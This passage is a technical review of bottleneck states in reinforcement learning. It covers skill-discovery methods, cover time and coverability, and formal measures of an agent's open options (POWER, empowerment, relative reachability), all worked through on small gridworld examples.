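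Mesbah and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where a third of actions failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. In the two-room grid, the method identified the doorway by episode 40, but by episode 50 it was also marking other states on the route to the goal. In a nine-room grid, it found some of the needed doorways. When half of all actions failed, it still identified states on the best route in three of the grids. In a continuous two-room environment, the counts were higher near the doorway, but the algorithm does not go on to select bottlenecks.

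The method depends on values learned for a particular goal, so it is closer to the value-relative definition than to the strict one. But it detects where the best action differs between neighbouring states, which can also happen at a corner that the agent could avoid with little loss of value. Mesbah and colleagues compare their method with visit counts only by showing maps of the results, because they say no quantitative criterion exists, but one does exist for strict bottlenecks in a small grid. We can fix a start and a target, find the dominators exactly, and count how many of them a method finds and how many other states it reports.

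### Rewards as electric current

A more recent method uses value functions instead of a graph. *Learning Interpretable Options by Identifying Reward Diffusion Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduces Value Power Strength (VPS), a score that estimates how strongly each state affects the spread of reward to other states. The agent computes VPS from value functions it learns for random reward signals. The score is based on an analogy between the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that follow it, and Kirchhoff's current law, under which the current flowing into a point in a circuit equals the current flowing out.

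We can make the analogy exact in a simple case. This derivation is worked here and is not the paper's formula for VPS. Suppose the agent can move both ways along every link, takes each available link with the same probability p, and otherwise stays where it is. The value of a state is then

V(s) = R(s) + γ · [V(s) + p · Σ (V(s′) − V(s))]

where the sum runs over the neighbours of s. Rearranging gives

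R(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γp · Σ (V(s) − V(s′))

If we treat value as voltage, the reward is current that enters the circuit at s. The first term is the current that leaks out, and the rest flows to neighbouring states with lower values. A larger γ reduces the leak at a given voltage, so rewards affect the values of more distant states.

Now give every state an independent random reward with variance 1, and let γ be close to 1. The leak is then almost the same at every state and equals the average reward. If a single link joins a part with m states to one with n states, it has to carry the whole difference between the rewards on one side and the leak there. The variance of this current is

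mn/(m + n)

A link between two rooms with 50 states each has a variance of 25, while a link to a single dead-end state in an environment of the same size has a variance of 0.99. Inside an open room, current can spread over many parallel links. The power lost in a link is proportional to the square of its current, so on average a link between two large regions stands out. In the eight-state example with directions ignored, the link between d and y has a variance of 12/8 = 1.5, and the links to h, x and z have 7/8 each. The link between d and y has the highest variance and is also the one that the normalised cut selects.

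The circuit analogy has a limit, because ordinary circuit links carry current in both directions but an agent can't return through a one-way door. The Bellman equation still holds, so the agent can learn its values, but the environment no longer corresponds to such a circuit. Because the rewards are random, a high score indicates that a state is a graded bottleneck on average over many goals. It doesn't establish that every path to some target uses the state, or that a particular goal requires it.

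The paper tests VPS in gridworlds, a taxi task, a continuous maze called PointMaze and Atari 2600 games. According to its abstract, the method finds meaningful subgoals and "substantially improves exploration efficiency", using skills that take the agent towards bottlenecks or away from them. Better exploration is weak evidence that these subgoals are bottlenecks, because Şimşek and Barto found that even skills with randomly chosen subgoals sometimes improved learning, though by much less than skills based on betweenness.

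### Subgoals that cover many states

Learning from values avoids storing a graph, but it doesn't determine whether two observations are the same bottleneck. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that most methods make subgoals too specific by requiring every feature of the state to match. Each skill then works only in a narrow region, and the agent ends up with more skills than it can manage. Their algorithm instead selects a few relevant features for each subgoal. It explored quickly in three environments with image inputs and rare rewards, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

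A subgoal that specifies only some features of the state is a set of states, like a planning landmark. If an agent can reach a door by two corridors and its state records which one it used, the door corresponds to two states, which together form a cut set. The subgoal "at the door" includes both. Choosing features well can therefore recover a bottleneck that a more detailed state description hides, but a feature that is useful for exploration need not define a cut set.

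*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent with skills designed to take it to states that seem far away, rather than to bottlenecks. In the eight-state example, the state furthest from s0 is z. No other state lies behind z, but an agent that learns to reach it must also learn to go through the door.

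## How bottlenecks affect exploration and learning

The polytope of profiles contains every way an agent could divide its time, including the ways that take it straight through a bottleneck. An agent that has just started learning can't choose among them, because it doesn't know where the rewards are or which actions lead there. Until it finds a reward, it acts nearly at random, so its profile stays close to that of the random policy. In the eight-state example at γ = 0.9, an agent that picks each action with equal probability makes 1.99 discounted visits to z, while the best policy for reaching z makes 6.56.

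That agent still reaches z in one run out of three, so the door is not much of an obstacle. A bottleneck delays a random agent much more when the region in front of it has many other places to go.

### A random walk between two rooms

A simple example has two rooms with ten states each. The agent can move between any two states in the same room in one step, but only one link connects the rooms. We call the two states it connects, one in each room, the door states. At every step the agent follows one of the links available from its current state, chosen with equal probability, so its path is a random walk. The calculations for this example are our own.

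Conductance measures how easily a random walk leaves part of a graph. For a part A, it is the number of links leaving A divided by vol(A), the number of link ends in A, or by the volume of the rest of the graph if that is smaller. The conductance of the whole graph, φ, is the lowest value for any choice of A. Each room has 45 internal links with 90 ends, plus one end of the link between the rooms, so its volume is 91. One link leaves it, so φ = 1/91. If all 20 states were in one fully connected room, φ would be 10/19.

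In the long run, a random walk uses every link equally often in each direction. A room's conductance is therefore the chance that a walk now in that room leaves it on the next step, and the agent crosses about once every 91 steps. If it starts away from the door, its first crossing takes 100 steps on average, nine to reach the door state and 91 to cross from there. The shortest route takes two steps. It would still take two with 100 states in each room, but the agent would cross only about once every 9,901 steps.

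Cheeger's inequality relates conductance to the eigenvectors that spectral methods use to find bottlenecks. It is the graph version of a geometric result that Jeff Cheeger proved in 1970. Let λ₂ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, which equals 1 minus the multiplier in the earlier calculation on the eight-state example. Then

φ²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2φ

If the agent is more likely to be in one room than the other, λ₂ determines how quickly that imbalance disappears. Here λ₂ is 0.0186, so the imbalance shrinks by a factor of 0.981 per step and takes about 37 steps to halve. The right-hand inequality guarantees that a narrow passage between two large parts slows the walk, and the left-hand one guarantees that a slow walk means the graph has a narrow passage somewhere, though the left-hand bound can be loose. Here the lower and upper bounds on λ₂ are 0.00006 and 0.0220.

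### Cover time

An agent that doesn't know where the reward is may have to visit every state to find it. The cover time of a graph is the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state, from the worst starting state. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* that the expected time to find a reward in an unknown state is at most the cover time.

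In one fully connected room of 20 states, a random walk takes 67 steps on average to visit every state (the cover time). With two rooms of ten joined by a door, a walk that starts at a non-door state takes 127 steps on average to reach a particular non-door state in the other room, so the cover time is longer than that.

For a graph with n states, Jinnai and colleagues use an upper bound by Broder and Karlin, which for large n is approximately

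cover time ≤ n² · ln n / λ₂

A designer can lower the bound by increasing λ₂, but the bound can be very loose. For the two rooms, it is about 64,000 steps, while a sharper bound by Peter Matthews shows that the cover time is below 453 steps.

These results require that the agent can go back the way it came. In the eight-state example, the agent cannot leave h, x or z, so no single run can visit every state and the cover time is infinite. The agent has to explore over many runs, each starting from s0.

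### Skills that lead to bottlenecks

If the agent loses time because it rarely crosses the link by chance, we could give it a skill for crossing. Suppose every state in a room has one extra choice that takes the agent to the door state and across to the other room. At the door state, this choice is just the existing link. Every state then has ten choices, one of which crosses, so the agent crosses after ten decisions on average instead of 100. Reaching a particular non-door state in the other room takes an average of 30 decisions, or at most 33 steps, instead of 127.

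Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated this idea in a grid of four rooms. An agent with skills for reaching the doorways found the shortest path to a goal in far fewer trials than an agent with only single-step actions. A third agent, with skills for reaching corners, learned much more slowly than the one with no skills. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) gives theoretical support for skills in general, describing simple cases in which an agent with suitable skills provably loses much less reward while learning than one without skills.

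Solway and colleagues define the best set of skills for a given set of tasks. They divide the graph into connected regions and give the agent a skill for each way of leaving each region. They then consider every policy the agent could have, including its choices within each skill, and calculate the fraction that solve all the tasks by the shortest paths. The best division maximizes this fraction.

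Adding skills can raise the fraction, because the agent settles the choices inside a region once and can reuse them in every task that crosses the region. But each new skill also lowers the fraction by adding an alternative that the agent could wrongly choose. Solway and colleagues prove that the division with the highest fraction also minimises the geometric mean number of attempts needed to solve a task or subtask by trial and error. In the four-room grid, the best division separates the rooms at the doorways. Of the four divisions they compared, the best took an average of 685 attempts and the worst took 65,947.

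The result depends on which tasks the agent faces. These calculations used every shortest-path problem in the graph, and many shortest paths between rooms go through the doorways. The method compares only skills for leaving regions and assumes that the agent already has them. It doesn't count the time an agent would spend discovering where the doorways are.

### How people choose subgoals

The same study tested whether people divide up an unfamiliar environment in this way. In the first experiment, 40 participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map, learning only which three locations were next to each one. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. Two locations formed a bottleneck between the halves of the town. After an adjustment for chance, participants made these their first choice 4.4 times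 as often as the other locations.

In the second experiment, ten participants had to name locations on the shortest route between two places, and tended to name the bottleneck first. In the third, 21 participants judged whether a location lay on the shortest route, and gave correct answers faster when that location was at the bottleneck. The fourth used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between regions of the puzzle's graph. Of 35 participants, 17 chose the solution with fewer crossings more often, and seven chose the other more often.

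A later model, in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, reproduces the result of the second experiment. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* offers a competing explanation, that people choose subgoals that reduce the effort of planning individual actions. A model based on this idea predicted subgoal choices well in a large behavioural experiment. Under either explanation, the participants in the town experiments had already practised the connections between locations, so their choices are evidence that bottlenecks are useful for planning in a familiar environment, which is a different problem from exploring a new one.

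### When doorway skills slow exploration

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how doorway skills affect exploration. They measured diffusion time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. In a grid with four rooms, diffusion time increased when they added four skills that each took the agent from anywhere in one room to the nearest doorway.

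A planner can ignore a skill that leads to a doorway when the skill doesn't help with the current problem, but an agent that chooses at random keeps using such skills and returning to the doorways. To reach a corner far from the doorways, the agent has to choose many single steps in a row, because one use of a skill can undo dozens of steps.

A corridor with a door at one end shows how large this effect is. The agent starts at the door and must reach the other end, ten steps away. At the door it always steps into the corridor, and elsewhere it steps forwards or backwards with equal probability. It takes 100 steps on average to reach the far end. If we add a skill that returns the agent to the door, and the agent chooses among forwards, backwards and the skill with equal probability, the average rises to 19,305 decisions. If we also add a skill for walking to the far end, and the agent still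 chooses uniformly, the average falls to about 2.5 decisions, or at most about 25 steps.

This problem did not appear in the two fully connected rooms because every state was one step from the door. A doorway skill makes it easier to move between rooms but harder to explore the parts of a room far from the door. Which effect matters more depends on the size and shape of the rooms and on where the reward is.

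In a second set of tests, Machado and colleagues varied the start and the goal. Their own skills did better than doorway skills when the goal was far from the doorways, but doorway skills were more competitive when it was closer. The agents chose at random among actions and skills throughout training, and learned values only for the actions. An agent that learns which skills are useful, as a hierarchical learner can, could stop using a doorway skill that led it away from the goal. The finding therefore applies most strongly before the agent has found any reward.

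### Eigenoptions

Machado and colleagues propose an alternative set of skills they call eigenoptions. Each comes from an eigenvector e of the graph Laplacian, where e assigns a number e(s) to every state s. While using the skill, the agent ignores the environment's rewards and instead gets e(s′) − e(s) for moving from s to s′. It follows the best policy for this reward and stops when it can't gain any more. Reversing the signs of all the numbers gives a second skill, which leads the other way.

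The eigenvector we calculated for the eight-state example has its highest value, 1, at h and its lowest, −1.43, at z. If we reverse the signs, the agent gains 0.87 by going from the door to y but only 0.07 by going to x. The skill therefore takes the agent through the door and on to z, although the bottleneck is not a subgoal.

Later eigenvectors change sign more often across the graph and generally give shorter skills. In the four-room grid, the fifth eigenoption is the first that stops at a doorway. Because most of the skills are available almost everywhere, the agent can use them in sequence to reach different parts of the grid.

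Exploration also got worse when Machado and colleagues added only a few eigenoptions. The diffusion time rose at first, and fell well below that of the plain random walk only after they had added enough. When they tested learning with a reward in the corner opposite the start, they got the best results with 64 skills. Random subgoals were much less effective. Most random sequences of skills increased the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had a skill for reaching almost every state.

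*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) derives the same kind of skill from state-visitation profiles. The successor representation is a table whose rows are the profiles of a fixed policy, one for each start state. An agent can estimate it from experience without first building the graph. Under a random policy, the agent usually stays in a room for a while, so two states in the same room have more similar rows than two states in different rooms. The leading eigenvectors of the table capture these differences between regions.

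### Covering options

Jinnai and colleagues choose skills to reduce the bound on cover time. Each of their covering options starts in one state and ends in another, so it acts like an extra link in the graph. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the eigenvector that belongs to λ₂, known as the Fiedler vector. States with a link between them tend to get similar values.
2. Take the states with the highest and lowest values, and train two skills that go between them by the shortest path, one in each direction.
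3. Add the new link to the graph and repeat until there are enough skills.

In our two rooms, the nine ordinary states in one room share the highest value and the nine in the other share the lowest, so the algorithm links an ordinary state in one room to one in the other. Two links now join the rooms, so the conductance rises from 1/91 to 2/92, or 1/46, and λ₂ rises from 0.0186 to 0.0375. The agent crosses once in 46 decisions, or 47 steps, since the new skill takes three steps. The earlier crossing skill helped more, because the agent can start a covering option in only one state.

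Jinnai and colleagues compared eight covering options with eight eigenoptions in a four-room grid. They restricted the eigenoptions to a single starting state as well.

| Skills added | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eight eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Eight covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Covering options reduced the cover time by 39%, compared with 36% for eigenoptions. They matched or outperformed eigenoptions in learning tests on six tasks, though the main comparison averaged only five runs. In one large maze, agents that added covering options during exploration reliably found the goal, while an agent with single-step actions didn't.

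The paper's theorem shows that each skill lowers an upper bound on the expected number of steps to visit every state, but only when λ₂ is not a repeated eigenvalue. It doesn't show that the expected number itself falls, although the abstract claims this is proven. The paper notes that adding a link to a graph can increase its cover time. The method also assumes that the agent can reverse every move, so the guarantee doesn't extend to one-way bottlenecks.

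The 2021 paper by Machado and colleagues compares eigenoptions and covering options again, this time letting eigenoptions start in almost any state. With few skills, eigenoptions were much worse, because the agent kept using them and some states became almost impossible to reach. With enough skills, eigenoptions gave a lower diffusion time than the same number of covering options. Even one covering option reduced the median diffusion time. An agent with only a few skills therefore does better if each is available in few states.

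### What recent work finds

Later methods, such as the one in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023), approximate the Laplacian's eigenvectors with neural networks, which makes the approach usable when there are too many states to list.

In their 2025 survey, Klissarov and colleagues treat bottleneck skills as generally helpful for exploration, for working out which choices led to a reward, and for transferring knowledge between tasks. They describe Laplacian-based methods as designed specifically for exploration. They also warn that an unsuitable hierarchy can slow learning, and that the agent has to use its skills for long enough to justify the effort of discovering them.

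Wayfarer, one of the two 2026 methods described earlier, doesn't aim for bottlenecks. The other, based on Value Power Strength (VPS), uses skills that lead both towards and away from them. The better exploration reported for VPS therefore doesn't contradict the 2017 finding, which was about an agent whose only skills led to doorways.

### Coverability

All these measures describe how a random agent behaves. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses a quantity it calls coverability to answer whether a better learner could explore the same environment efficiently. Coverability is the sum, over all states, of the largest share of time that any policy can spend in each one. It is low when different policies spend their time in much the same states.

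For the eight-state example at γ = 0.9, dividing each entry in the table of profiles by 10 gives the largest shares.

| State | s0 | u | v | h | d | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.081 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 3.38 |

Coverability can range from 1 to the number of states, which is 8 here. This report adapts the definition of Xie and colleagues by adding discounting and using one entry per state. They work with runs of fixed length. For each time step, they find the largest probability that any policy gives to each state-action pair and add these up over all pairs. Coverability is the highest of these sums across time steps. By their definition, the example, which has 12 state-action pairs, has a coverability of 5 for runs of at least five steps.

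Coverability also describes the best dataset an agent could hope to learn from. Suppose we want each state's share of the data to be at least 1/C of the largest share of time any policy spends there. These largest shares add up to 3.38, while the shares of the data add up to 1, so C must be at least 3.38. Sampling each state in proportion to its largest share achieves this minimum, and puts about 27% of the data at h and only 2.4% at the door.

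The main theorem is that an agent can explore efficiently when coverability is low, even if nobody gives it this dataset. The agent keeps every value function that is consistent with its experience so far and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. If that function predicts a large reward behind a door, the agent goes to look, and either finds the reward or rules out the prediction. Over T runs of H steps, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows roughly as H · √(C · T · log N), where C is the coverability and N is the number of value functions it considers, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero as T grows.

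The door in the eight-state example lowers coverability, because the delay limits how much time any policy can spend behind it. If the agent could also go straight from s0 to x, y and z, the largest share any policy could give each of them would be 0.9, and the sum would be 3.96.

Bottlenecks can make random exploration very unlikely to succeed even when coverability, as Xie and colleagues define it, is low. Suppose an agent has to pass 20 one-way doors, and at each door one action leads to the next door and the other to a dead end it can't leave. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing all 20 in a single run. But coverability is only 3, however many doors there are, because at any time step the agent can only be at one particular door or in the dead end. An agent that remembers which actions led to the dead end and avoids them needs at most 21 runs.

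Coverability is also less sensitive to how we describe the states. If the agent's camera also records whether it is raining, the door becomes two states and neither is a strict bottleneck. Xie and colleagues prove that adding such detail doesn't raise coverability, as long as the agent's actions don't affect it.

The theorem requires the set of value functions to be complete, which is a demanding condition. If we take any function in the set and calculate the best value one step earlier, the result must also be in the set. The paper leaves open whether it is enough for the set to contain the correct value function. The bound also limits the number of runs, not the amount of computation, and choosing the most promising function from a large set can be difficult.

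## What an agent gives up by passing a bottleneck

An agent that has learned its environment can go straight through a bottleneck, but it may then be unable to reach some other states. In the eight-state example, an agent at the door d can still get to x, y and z, but it can no longer return home to h. How much it has lost depends on its goal. It has lost nothing if its goal is to be in x, but it can no longer achieve its goal if that goal is to be in h. We can measure the loss without choosing a single goal by averaging over many goals.

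### POWER

Turner and colleagues define a measure of this kind, which they call POWER. It takes a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, finds the best value the agent can get from a state s, and averages the result over draws, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best value from s under the drawn reward function R, and E is the average over draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the first step's reward, which the agent can't affect because it is already in s. The remaining discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per discounted visit. Without that factor, the measure would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

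In the calculations below, each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent with no choices collects 1/2 on average, which is the lowest possible POWER. The highest possible POWER is the expected value of the largest reward among all the states, which is 8/9 when there are eight states. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and then stay there.

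POWER is easiest to calculate as γ approaches 1. Rewards along the way then have no weight, so the agent heads for the best of the k states where it can settle. The chance that all k rewards are below t is tᵏ, so the expected value of the largest is 1 − ∫₀¹ tᵏ dt = k/(k + 1).

| State | Where the agent can settle | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | h, x, y, z | 4/5 |
| u, v, d | x, y, z | 3/4 |
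| y | y, z | 2/3 |
| h, x, z | the state itself | 1/2 |

The agent loses access to home on its first step into a corridor, and its POWER falls by 1/20. Continuing to the door doesn't reduce POWER further, because the agent has no other way to go. At the door, going to x reduces POWER by 1/4, but going to y reduces it by only 1/12, since an agent in y can still choose between y and z. If the agent later moves to z, its POWER falls by another 1/6, to the same level as in x.

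We can work out the cost of any one-way bottleneck of this type. Suppose the agent can settle in k states in front of it and m states beyond it. By going through, it loses

(k + m)/(k + m + 1) − m/(m + 1) = k/((m + 1)(k + m + 1))

With k = 1 and m = 3, this is the 1/20 above. With ten places like home, it would be 10/56, or about 0.18. With one home and 99 states beyond the door, it would be about 0.0001. An agent can therefore give up very little by passing a one-way bottleneck, even if it is the only way into a region, when that region offers many more choices than the one before the bottleneck.

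### When the agent can come back

Now suppose h, x and z each have an extra action that leads back to s0. The agent can still stay where it is, but it can now get from any state to any other, returning from y through z. The door is still a strict bottleneck, but it is now two-way, so an agent that goes through it can come back later.

Turner and colleagues use recurrent state distributions to compare the two versions in the long run. These distributions are the limits of the scaled profiles (1 − γ)f as γ approaches 1, and they give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The one-way version has four from s0, one for settling in each of h, x, y and z. The seven profiles reduce to four because the agent visits each corridor at most once. There are three distributions from d and one from x.

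The two-way version adds loops. Alternating between s0 and h, for example, is best when s0 has a very high reward and h a fairly high one. This loop alone raises the average best reward from 0.8 to 0.808, and longer loops through the door raise it a little further. All of these behaviours are available from every state, so POWER is the same everywhere as γ approaches 1.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that in every "communicating" MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability, all states are equally good places to start for long-run average reward (Proposition F.180). In a finite MDP of this kind, an agent that keeps trying to reach a state will get there with probability 1, and the time it spends travelling doesn't affect the long-run average. This is true for any reward function, so the result holds for every bounded distribution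 over rewards. Even a door that works only one time in ten makes no difference, provided the agent can eventually return.

Corollary F.178, a related result, gives conditions under which POWER falls. If an agent in s can reach s′ with probability 1, then at γ = 1 the POWER of s′ is at most that of s, because the agent can go to s′ and continue from there. In a deterministic environment, POWER is strictly lower at s′ exactly when some non-dominated recurrent state distribution is available from s but not from s′. In the example, moving from s0 to u removes the distribution with all its weight on h, while moving from u to d removes none.

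The strict part requires a distribution that gives every state a chance of having the best reward, like the uniform one used here. If only x ever had a reward, losing access to home would not reduce the reward the agent could get.

The condition that the agent reaches s′ with probability 1 also matters. Suppose a new state has a single action that leads to d or h with equal chance. Its POWER at γ = 1 is the average of d's 3/4 and h's 1/2, or 0.625. The agent's POWER rises if it lands at d and falls if it lands at h, but its expected POWER stays the same. The thesis proves that at γ = 1 no action can raise POWER in expectation (Proposition F.219).

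### What impatience changes

An agent with γ below 1 loses something even when it can come back, because returning takes time. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues limits this loss for neighbouring states. If s and s′ can each reach the other in one step with probability 1, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

The proof uses the fact that an agent in s′ can always go to s first. It collects at least b on that step and can then do anything an agent in s could do. This gives POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s), and the bound follows because POWER(s) cannot exceed c.

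In the two-way version, s0 and h are neighbours of this kind, so their POWER differs by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the one-way version, the difference is 0.26 at γ = 0.9, but the bound does not apply because h has no action back to s0. Applying the argument repeatedly shows that if two states can each reach the other deterministically in k steps, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). In the two-way version, s0 and d are two steps apart in each direction, so their POWER differs by at most 0.19 at γ = 0.9.

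The next table shows how POWER varies with γ in the one-way version.

| State | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| u, v | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| d | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| y | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| h, x, z | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At γ = 0, POWER depends only on the next state. The agent can choose among three next states from the start s0 and two from each of the door d and y, so it loses no POWER by going from d to y. As γ rises, the third state beyond the door begins to affect POWER, and d has more POWER than y. s0 always has more POWER than d, but the gap shrinks to less than 0.01 around γ = 0.65.

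For an impatient agent, walking up to the bottleneck also increases POWER. At γ = 0.9, POWER rises from 0.714 in the corridor (u) to 0.738 at the door (d). An agent in u has to go through d, whose reward it can't choose, before it can decide anything. The thesis gives a general formula for such delays, which in this case is POWER(u) = (1 − γ)/2 + γ · POWER(d). The increase disappears as γ approaches 1.

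Impatience can reverse which of two moves preserves more POWER. Suppose s0 had an extra action leading straight to y. That action would give the agent a choice of two states immediately, while entering a corridor would give it a choice of three states later. y has more POWER than the corridor when γ is below 0.752, and less when γ is above it.

These differences matter when the goal may change. The thesis considers a supervisor who lets an agent act for t steps and then switches it to the best policy for the correct goal. It measures the loss as a proportion of the gap between the best and worst values the agent could have achieved from the start. If the agent can return to the start within k steps from wherever it might be after t steps, it loses at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, whatever the correct goal is (Proposition F.246).

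Suppose the agent goes through u to x, arriving at time 3, and the supervisor then explains that it should have gone home (to h). In the two-way version, the agent can return to s0 at time 4 and reach h at time 5. At γ = 0.9 it gets 5.90 discounted visits to h instead of 9, a loss of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In the one-way version it can never get home, so it loses all 9. The proposition assumes that the agent accepts the correction.

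### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure of open options, doesn't use rewards. Turner and colleagues, following Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), define it as the most information, in bits, that the agent's actions can convey about the state it observes n steps later. In a deterministic environment where the agent can observe the state, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly n steps.

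| State | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| u, v | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| d | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h, x, z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a horizon of four or more steps, empowerment ranks the states in the same order as POWER for γ near 1, because both then depend only on the number of states where the agent can settle. With a horizon of two steps, empowerment is higher at the door than at the start. An agent that leaves s0 must be either at home or at the door two steps later, because both corridors lead there. In this example, POWER does not rank the door above the start at any discount rate.

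### Relative reachability

A third measure comes from work on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when the agent loses access to states. It first defines the reachability of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to reach y and γᵣ is a discount rate used only for this purpose. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

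The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σᵧ max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach don't reduce it.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones, since breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the original state unreachable. In a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, both possible pushes are irreversible, so they receive the same simple penalty. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the push that leaves the box stuck in a corner, because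 that push rules out every state in which the box is elsewhere. In the one-way door example, the simple penalty is likewise 1 for both entering a corridor and going home.

The baseline determines which losses the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause. In another of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. An agent near a door that was about to lock by itself would also have a reason to hold it open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing on that one step, and to project both outcomes forward to include delayed effects.

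### Where the measures disagree

The eight-state example has no "do nothing" action in s0, so the comparison below uses the state before each move as the baseline. It evaluates POWER as γ approaches 1, empowerment with a horizon of at least four steps, and reachability with γᵣ = 1.

| Move | POWER lost | Empowerment lost (bits) | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to h | 0.300 | 2.00 | 0.875 |
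| s0 to u | 0.050 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
| u to d | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| d to x | 0.250 | 1.58 | 0.375 |
| d to y | 0.083 | 0.58 | 0.250 |
| y to z | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

In the two-way version, every entry would be zero for a long enough horizon, because the agent can recover anything it leaves behind. In the one-way version, the measures disagree because they count different things. An agent that enters corridor u can't return to s0 or use corridor v, so relative reachability counts both as losses, along with home. It therefore gives the same penalty for entering the corridor as for going from the door to x. POWER falls five times as much for the move to x as for entering the corridor, because s0 and v were only places to pass through.

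The better answer depends on why we are measuring. If a vase stood in corridor v and someone wanted the agent to be able to return to it, losing access to v would matter, even though the agent could never have stayed there permanently. The loss wouldn't matter if the agent's only objective were long-run reward.

The measures also treat gains differently. Suppose the agent would be in x if it did nothing, but goes to y instead. It can then settle in y or z, but can no longer reach x. POWER is higher by 1/6, but the relative reachability penalty is 1/8 because of the loss of x. Krakovna and colleagues also describe attainable utility, a measure from Turner and others that averages the absolute change in best value over a set of reward functions. With uniform rewards, γ near 1, and values scaled by 1 − γ, that average is 1/3 here. It is larger than the change in POWER because attainable utility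 adds the sizes of gains and losses, which partly cancel in POWER.

### The case against empowerment, and a reply

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment is a poor measure of an agent's control over its future. They object first to the horizon n, which someone has to choose and which is unrelated to the agent's discount rate. In one of their environments, empowerment has one value for odd n and another for even n, so it doesn't converge as n grows. The reversal between the start and the door at n = 2 is a milder case of the same problem.

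Their other objection is that empowerment is calculated separately for each future time, so it doesn't capture how choices at different times combine. We can show this with a smaller environment than theirs. An agent moves to corridor u or v on the first step, then to end x or y on the second, where it stays. In one version, u leads only to x and v only to y. In the other, each corridor leads to both ends. After any number of steps, the agent can be in exactly two states in both versions, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But in the second version, the agent can pick the better corridor and the better end independently. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first version and 0.667 in the second.

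Replacing the fixed horizon with a random one can answer the first objection to empowerment. The potential empowerment of Ji and colleagues does this, and in our earlier calculation it was higher at s0 than at d. But it doesn't answer the second objection. Potential empowerment still depends on seeing the agent in only one state, so it is γ bits in both versions of the small environment.

Turner and colleagues concede that a different change might deal with such cases, namely measuring how much information the agent's policy conveys about the whole sequence of states instead of a single state. With deterministic policies, this measure gives 1 bit in the first version of the small environment and 2 bits in the second. In the eight-state example, it gives log₂ 7 (2.81 bits) at s0 and log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) at d. However, it gives as much weight to a brief choice of corridor as to a permanent choice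 of where to settle, which POWER avoids by discounting.

The thesis conjectures that in a deterministic environment with at least one state the agent can't leave, empowerment gives a lower bound on POWER. An agent that can reach any of several states at time t can at least choose the best of them for that step. For s0 at γ = 0.9, the tightest such bound is 0.525, while the actual POWER is 0.764. As γ approaches 1, the bound falls to 1/2 regardless of empowerment, because a single step then has almost no weight.

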